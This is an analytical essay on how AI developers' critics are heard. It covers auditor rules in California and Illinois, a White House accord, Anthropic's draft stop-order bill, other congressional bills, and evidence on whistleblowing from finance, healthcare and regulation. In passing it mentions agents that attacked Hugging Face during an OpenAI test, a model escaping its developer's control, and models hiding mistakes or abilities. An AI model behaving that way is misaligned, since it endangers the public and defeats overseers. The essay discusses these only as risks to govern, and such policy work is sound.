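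An earlier version of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only during the audit, although a broader rule bans relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Experts in this field do change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists contributors who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. A year's wait would have made auditors harder to recruit, but it would also have given them less reason to be lenient with a future employer.

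California will have a list of qualified auditors, but nobody will be required to use them. Illinois requires an audit but keeps no list, so a developer could meet that requirement by hiring an organisation that California has approved. Combining the two in this way would probably work better than either law alone.

### The White House Accord

Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of it. Each company promises controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

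The reported terms include no start date and no rules on who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see or whether the public learns the result. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves". The signatories acknowledged that turning the promises into law may eventually make sense.

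### How Anthropic's draft would stop a model

Anthropic shared its draft bill privately with a few congressional offices, and Politico revealed it on 16 October 2026. The draft builds on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

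These developers would have to undergo periodic reviews by evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. As in Illinois, a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. A bad finding could lead to a stop order in four steps:

1. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" reports it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
2. The Commerce Secretary personally approves a detailed case for stopping the model.
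3. A judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., decides the case from scratch, without deferring to the department. The government must explain how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work.
4. If the judge grants the order, it expires after 45 days. To renew it, the government has to prove its whole case again.

The 72-hour rule and the choice of court come from Politico's reporting, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* repeats. The Secretary's personal approval, the burden of proof and the 45-day limit come from Wiblin, who opposes the draft.

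The risk would have to meet California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As reporters describe it, this list of causes is shorter than California's, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A judge could stop a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. This is an advance, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. But no other federal department could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audit requirement might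 never take effect.

### Who should be able to ask for a stop order

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody uses the power. He compared it to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. He also argued for common national rules on disclosing tests and reporting incidents, and said states would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability.

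Anthropic has particular reason to fear abuse of a power to stop releases. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. On 12 June, American export restrictions forced it to cut off access to two of its models, which returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Wiblin accepts that hostile officials could use a broad power over models to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research.

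But he thinks Anthropic's answer would leave the government almost unable to act. The draft requires a "present or impending" danger, and Wiblin says it is unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would qualify. Zvi objects to the comparison with workplaces because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He adds that even in workplace safety, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court soon afterwards.

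The summer's incidents partly support the critics. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below the draft's threshold, so the government would have struggled to justify a stop order even during the attack. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

Commerce would also rely heavily on evaluators' reports, and an evaluator that reported an imminent risk could lose the client that had chosen it. Cimino wrote that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". The simplest remedy might be for Commerce to assign the evaluators, although a hostile administration could abuse that power too.

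Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, which would address both fears fairly well. One reluctant Commerce Secretary could not keep a dangerous model running, and no official could shut down a company out of spite, because a judge would still have to approve every order.

The draft is confusing about whether states could still stop a model. It mentions their power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but doesn't connect that clause to the part that overrides state law. As written, the draft would therefore let states keep this power, though Wiblin finds it hard to see why the clause is there unless Anthropic meant to remove the power.

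The case for overriding state audits is weaker than the case for involving a judge. Illinois has already addressed much of the duplicate reporting that companies understandably dislike. A developer can satisfy the Illinois Act by following a federal law that requires equivalent audits and incident reports, once state officials approve that law as a substitute. Congress could therefore set a strong national standard without overriding the one in Illinois.

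### Other bills in Congress

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. Zvi also considers it weaker overall, but calls its power over internal use a big improvement on earlier rules. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in the summer of 2026, and it would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. In a June draft, they had proposed independent safety audits, incident reports and a three-year override of state laws on model development, according to Semafor.

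Senate Majority Leader John Thune has drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal unveiled an older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. It would replace hired evaluators with government ones. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to the Department of Energy before release and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that violators would face steep daily fines. The department's testers would not depend on developers for business, but the department would have to recruit people with the right skills. Developers would have to take part before they could release a model, but Biometric Update mentions no result that the model would have to achieve.

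Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, when it was out of session for the midterm elections. On 5 November Baker Botts still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Any of these bills, like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, will have to start again if it has not passed by January 2027.

An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give the federal government a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier version asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

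### A danger found two weeks before launch

Suppose that on 1 March 2029 Dana, the invented tester, finds that a model due for release on 15 March can guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus. All the state duties will be in effect by then. Suppose also that Congress has passed Anthropic's draft in its leaked form. In the table, each scheme applies on its own, and Dana's firm has whatever role that scheme offers an outside reviewer.

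| Scheme | Who must hear of the danger | When the public learns | Who can delay the release | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Probably at launch, from the developer's summary; the redacted audit report may follow later | The developer | At once, if it chooses |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer | No set date | The developer | At once, if it chooses |
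| White House Accord | The board committee | No set date | The developer, perhaps through the committee | At once, if it chooses |
| Anthropic's draft | The Department of Commerce | Possibly at launch or during a court case | The developer, or a judge at Commerce's request | No reported deadline for Commerce or the judge |

In Illinois, if Dana delivers her audit report on the day of her discovery, the developer has until 31 March to publish it, 16 days after the launch. The state also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger. But Dana's discovery doesn't count as an incident, because the danger hasn't hurt anyone yet. The Act treats some deception by a model as an incident even if no one is hurt, but not when it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

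The Illinois developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by launch day, so the public may not learn of the danger until 15 March, and then from the developer's own summary. If the launch violates the developer's own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty, but by then people will be using the model.

Neither of California's two laws requires anyone to publish Dana's report. AB 1405 gives her some of the protection she lacked under SB 53, because her own firm could not punish her for the kinds of whistleblowing the law specifies, but the developer could still give next year's contract to someone else.

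Under the Accord, Dana's finding should reach the board committee, which could postpone the launch that afternoon if the company has given it the authority. Illinois law doesn't require an audit report to reach the directors, so the voluntary Accord might work faster than the statute. But Dana could not enforce the Accord if the company kept the report from its board.

Of the four schemes, only Anthropic's draft could bring in someone outside the company with the power to stop the launch. If Dana completes her assessment on 1 March, Commerce must hear by 4 March, which leaves 11 days to get the Secretary's approval and a judge's order. If she still has two weeks of tests to run on 1 March, her deadline is 18 March, three days after the launch. Congress could fix this by counting the deadline from the day an evaluator discovers the danger.

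The developer might argue that blocking questions about viruses would be enough. If the judge agreed, the launch could go ahead with that restriction. If the judge instead stopped the release on 12 March, the order would expire on 26 April. The developer might be able to repair the model by then, but it could also do nothing and wait to see whether the government could prove its case again.

Federal officials might also act without any of these schemes. If the developer had agreed to a month of early access, officials would have had the model for about two weeks when Dana made her discovery, though nobody would have to send them her results. They could also try export controls, which Cimino says Anthropic's draft would leave in place. Zvi calls the government's use of them in June 2026 "terrible" and ad hoc, and says it damaged relations with American allies. Those controls did take two frontier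 models out of use for nearly three weeks.

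## What other fields show about heeding or excluding critics

The laws and agreements on AI critics are too new to show whether companies make better decisions when critics have more protection or power. Finance, healthcare and government have dealt with whistleblowers and outside advisers for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Most of this research concerns fraud, which is easier to prove than a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

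### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied past whistleblowers to work out how a government office that takes whistleblower reports about AI should operate. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri filled in 58 fields for each case from interviews, news reports and academic work, typically in 90 minutes to three hours.

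Where the sources left a question open, the two researchers gave a range, counting every unclear case as a no for the lower figure and as a yes for the higher one.

At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third had a grudge. Some therefore had both, and a company may be wrong to dismiss a critic's warning even if the critic is bitter. Money played a part in 27% of cases, although only four whistleblowers used an official process that could have paid them.

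Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. They want the office to pay whistleblowers a large share of any resulting penalty, and they want penalties high enough to outweigh what the company gained. They would ban retaliation, offer witness protection to people facing threats of violence, accept anonymous reports and guard whistleblowers' identities against hackers. Their other four recommendations are adequate staff and funding for the office, publicity and training, public endorsements to build trust, and advice for people unsure whether they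 have something to report.

The 30 cases support the ban on retaliation fairly directly, but the argument for rewards comes mostly from other research, since so few of the 30 whistleblowers could have received one. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. Beri and Baker still recommend anonymous reporting, which seems right, because whistleblowers who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous enough to be included in the 30.

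### What famous cases leave out

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only well-known, successful reports. Such a sample cannot show how often warnings are right. Suppose employees at AI companies give 1,000 safety warnings in a year, and 100 of them are correct. If reporters hear about 20 of the correct warnings and one of the mistaken ones, the public will think employees are right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

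Famous cases can't show how often companies ignore warnings, because a company that listens and fixes the fault usually has no disaster for anyone to report. If OpenAI's executives had acted on the two employees' emails about monitoring and prevented the Hugging Face breach, the emails would probably still be private.

*The Value & Storytelling of Compliance Data* (Welch and Penman, 2021) compares this problem to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, refused to sign off on the launch because of the cold, and his supervisor signed instead. The link between cold weather and damage to the rockets' rubber seals is hard to see in data from only the earlier flights with damaged seals, but obvious once the undamaged flights are included. Using all the data, Welch and Penman put the probability of a seal failure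 that day at 99%.

They conclude that internal warnings work better than news stories suggest. Penman is an executive at NAVEX, which sells reporting hotlines, so the conclusion suits her employer. But they are right that data is missing, and AI companies could supply it by recording every safety concern, what they did in response and whether the danger turned out to be real. The companies could then publish the totals without revealing who raised what.

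### Who exposes corporate fraud

A better method is to start with the wrongdoing and look for the person who exposed it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept the suits against large domestic companies, except those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then searched about 800 news articles per case to find who had first brought the alleged fraud to light.

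Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than the auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%), whose job it was to look. The news media and industry regulators each exposed 13%. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with first exposing the fraud at Enron, although Sherron Watkins, an employee, is usually called the whistleblower.

Dyck and colleagues think employees do well at exposing fraud because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. This should apply at least as strongly to AI, because investors can read a listed company's accounts, but nobody outside a frontier developer can routinely read its training records. Dyck and colleagues may have undercounted employees, since some of the journalists they credited could have had secret tips from staff.

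They also found no evidence that the protection the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees in 2002 had any effect, though their data cover only the law's first years. This is a reason not to assume that SB 53 will produce many reports simply by forbidding retaliation.

The other finding is that auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose that client than auditors who kept quiet, with no significant sign that they gained business elsewhere. Third-party AI evaluators face a similar risk. Even those that refuse payment, such as METR, still need developers to invite them back.

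The share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24% after a 2002 professional standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The scandals at Enron and WorldCom had also just alarmed the profession, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. Still, the increase suggests that Illinois could get more from its AI auditors by asking them to look for serious dangers as well as breaches of the developer's own framework.

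### Rewards and retaliation

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. These rewards are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they allowed for other differences between the industries.

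Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tested the effect of rewards more directly, using more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals court decisions had raised the potential rewards in some parts of the United States but not others. Compared with the rest, courts where rewards had increased received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case there, and somewhat more cases ended in a settlement.

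Critics of whistleblower rewards had predicted that employees would file many weak claims and stop telling their employers first. Dey and colleagues found no support for either prediction. But they could see only cases that reached a court, so they don't know what happened to concerns that stayed inside a company.

The employee whistleblowers said that most of their companies ignored the problem, 10% tried to cover it up and 6% opened an internal investigation. These figures come from people who went on to sue, and employees have much less reason to sue if their company fixes the problem.

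The same bias affects estimates of retaliation:

| Source | Whistleblowers studied | Share reporting retaliation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known cases | 57–67% | Interviews, news reports and academic work |
| Dyck and colleagues | Named employees who exposed large corporate frauds | 82% | The employees' own allegations |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued under the False Claims Act | 79% | The employees' lawsuits |

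The 82% comes from a group that Dey and colleagues put at only 17 people. Many of the employees whom Dyck and colleagues studied said they would stay silent if they had the choice again. None of the three figures measures the risk to an AI researcher of raising a concern with a manager without taking it further.

The long-term costs may be smaller than these figures suggest. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same gender and similar age in similar jobs. The whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500, up to ten years after they sued. But the researchers estimated each person's income from the typical income in their neighbourhood, so they would have missed large pay cuts among people who didn't move.

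A whistleblower in one study's sample could expect a reward of about $140,000, which is roughly three years' pay for an ordinary employee but about three months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Neither SB 53 nor the federal AI whistleblower bill offers such a reward.

### Reports made inside the company

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 listed American companies. NAVEX supplied the data. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8.1% concerned workplace safety and 0.7% concerned accounting.

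Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. This runs against the fear a company might have that many reports mean many problems. They summarized an earlier version of the study, with slightly fewer companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). In that version, an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use (a large but not extreme difference between companies) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the next three years.

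Stubben and Welch think early reports let managers fix problems before they reach court. Another explanation is that well-run companies both encourage reports and get sued less. The researchers controlled for other differences between companies but could not assign hotlines at random. They also found that companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less, which fits either explanation.

A hotline can also do harm if nothing is done about reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment that tested reporting systems under mild and hesitant punishment, which the researchers consider usual in practice. They warned that a company with such a system may appear to follow the rules while misconduct is common.

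AI companies could probably learn from the finding about volume. If a frontier developer with thousands of employees received two safety reports in a year, its board should ask whether staff trusted the reporting channel before taking the low number as a good sign. But the link with lawsuits comes from reports that were mostly about personnel matters, which a manager can often settle by interviewing a few people. Nobody can check in the same way whether a new training method will produce a deceptive model.

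Welch and Penman found that second-hand reports were more likely on average to point to a real problem than first-hand ones, and so were reports with less detail. A developer would therefore be unwise to reject a warning just because the employee heard about the danger from a colleague.

### What companies do after an allegation

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) examined 317 large listed companies where an employee had complained to the federal workplace safety agency between 2003 and 2010 about retaliation for whistleblowing, according to the university's press release (*Whistleblowers make a difference*, Newswise). For at least two years after the year of the allegation, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies did.

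Wilde also found that the companies had been more likely than others to misreport before the allegation, as POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* notes. This suggests that many of the whistleblowers were right. But some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because companies with unusually bad reporting tend to improve. His sample also leaves out employees who never complained of retaliation, including any whose employers welcomed their reports and corrected the accounts.

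Wilde's explanation is that managers expect regulators to look more closely once somebody has complained. Regulators do seem to punish companies more severely when a whistleblower is involved. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, compared enforcement cases with and without one. Penalties on companies were $30.5 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without, and prison sentences were 41.9 and 22.5 months, according to ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017). The researchers could not tell whether officials had used the whistleblowers' information. Employees may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway.

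The largest estimate of deterrence comes from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) studied four sets of successful whistleblower lawsuits that recovered $1.9 billion. He estimated that they saved Medicare nearly $19 billion more by discouraging further fraud. Most of this came from one set, the lawsuits over "outlier" payments, which are extra payments for unusually expensive patients. Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) quotes his estimate that these lawsuits saved $17.46 billion over five years. The other three sets saved about $1.4 billion between them, still more than they recovered.

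Leder-Luis chose large, successful cases, so the average lawsuit surely saves much less. But he calculated that these few saved more than the public costs of the whole programme since 1986. If reports about AI work the same way, an office that receives them could waste most of its time and still be worthwhile because it occasionally prevents something terrible.

The deterrent effect seems less likely to carry over. Regulators can fine companies for fraud, and prosecutors can send people to prison for it. An AI developer whose employee reports a dangerous but legal plan has much less to fear, at least in the United States. The results for fraud therefore apply best where the employee can point to a rule the developer broke, for example by making a false statement about a model's tests.

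### Dissent in small groups

Someone in a release meeting may notice a danger and say nothing. Welch and Penman cite two classic experiments. When psychologists let smoke into a room, 75% of people who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when two actors beside them noticed and ignored it. In another experiment, 75% of participants agreed at least once with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer.

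Some organisations try to solve this by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority whatever they personally believe. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this role with sincere dissent in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) and found that sincere dissenters stimulated more and better solutions. A plausible reason is that people take an objection less seriously when they know someone has to make it.

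A supporter of a launch whom the developer assigns to argue against it therefore can't fully replace employees who really think it is unsafe. Paid testing is still useful, because testers who try to break a model produce evidence worth having whatever they believe.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three to choose the best job candidate. Members held different pieces of information, and none could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did better, even when every member's initial choice was wrong, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensely.

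Release decisions can have the same structure. An engineer knows that some monitoring records are missing, an evaluator has seen the model hide a mistake, and a sales manager knows that a bank will give the model access to payments. These facts might be alarming together even if each seems tolerable alone. An outsider who objects for a poor reason could still prompt the three to share what they know.

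These were short exercises for volunteers with little at stake, and the job candidate problem had a correct answer. Executives who have promised investors a launch date may be much harder to persuade. The findings also don't help a critic who isn't part of the discussion.

### Experts who advise a regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts about some of the drugs and devices it reviews. The committees normally meet in public and vote on questions from the agency, which can overrule them. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the agency usually followed its advisers' recommendations, though disagreements were not rare.

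This may overstate the committee's influence. The FDA's own scientists study the same evidence, brief the committee and help frame its questions, so the agency might often have reached the same decision alone. Disagreements are a better test of that influence. In November 2020 a committee overwhelmingly rejected the evidence that Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, worked. The FDA approved it the following June, and three of the advisers resigned in protest.

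The advisers lost, but unlike OpenAI's wellbeing council, they had objected publicly. An AI company could fairly easily adopt the same open meetings and recorded votes, except for sessions on trade secrets or dangerous capabilities.

A frontier developer could not easily copy the FDA's position, because the agency rules on other companies' products and earns nothing from their sales, while the developer would be asking for advice about its own product. An advisory committee like the FDA's would probably have less influence at a developer.

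### Procedures for disagreement

Some agencies give their staff a formal way to object. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that try to resolve it. The second kind is more common where disputes are technical. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, an employee can submit a differing professional opinion. It goes to a review panel of three people, who ideally know the subject and are outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the panel's outcome.

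This gives the employee standing, and it would suit AI companies because their most important disputes are also technical. A panel like the commission's could judge whether a decision was right, which OpenAI's current review of safety concerns is not set up to do. Hastings-Woodhouse gives no figures on how often such panels side with the dissenter, and she notes that agencies have occasionally retaliated against people who used these channels.

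She also describes Toyota's production lines, where any worker who suspects a fault can pull a cord to halt the line. She proposes giving junior technical staff a similar power to pause training runs, with approval from increasingly senior people if the pause continues. This would go further than OpenAI's rule for alarms, since a worried employee could act before any monitor had detected a breach.

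The comparison with a factory works best for short pauses. A supervisor can inspect a faulty car door and decide what to do within minutes, but investigating whether a model is hiding its abilities could take weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone might use a pause for sabotage, which is partly why she would require senior approval to extend one.

### What it costs to listen

Anyone who invites warnings has to read them. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 people sift them. That is about 500 to 830 tips per person. In the first ten years of its reward programme, the commission received more than 52,000 tips and paid 214 people, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Do whistleblowing laws work*. Some unrewarded tips were accurate, since an accurate tip can lead to no penalty or repeat what officials already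 know.

Organisations' own figures suggest that many internal reports are well founded. In NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026), organisations substantiated more than half of the reports in nine of 24 categories. The rate was highest, at 83%, for imminent threats to people, animals or property. NAVEX drew on 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025, but it sells reporting hotlines, and each organisation judged the reports about itself. Imminent threats are also fairly easy to confirm. Reports about what a future model might do would probably be substantiated much less often, but that would not make them worthless.

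Stubben and Welch mention that poor performers who expect to be dismissed might file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection. They also point out that reports leave a record an opponent in a lawsuit could demand, which gives managers a selfish reason to discourage reporting. The same record would help a board find out what its managers knew.

Outside reviews have less obvious drawbacks. Homewood and colleagues warn that a mistaken review can create a false sense of security, and that employees may censor themselves when they know a reviewer is around. A mistaken review could be worse than none if it leads executives to relax their own checks. The researchers suggest reducing the burden on staff by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and meeting at the start to agree on the work.

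In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that committee members with financial ties only to the company whose product was under review were more likely to vote for it. She found no such bias among members who also had ties to its competitors. If AI evaluators behave similarly, a ban on working for two developers at once could make them more lenient, because each would depend on a single company.
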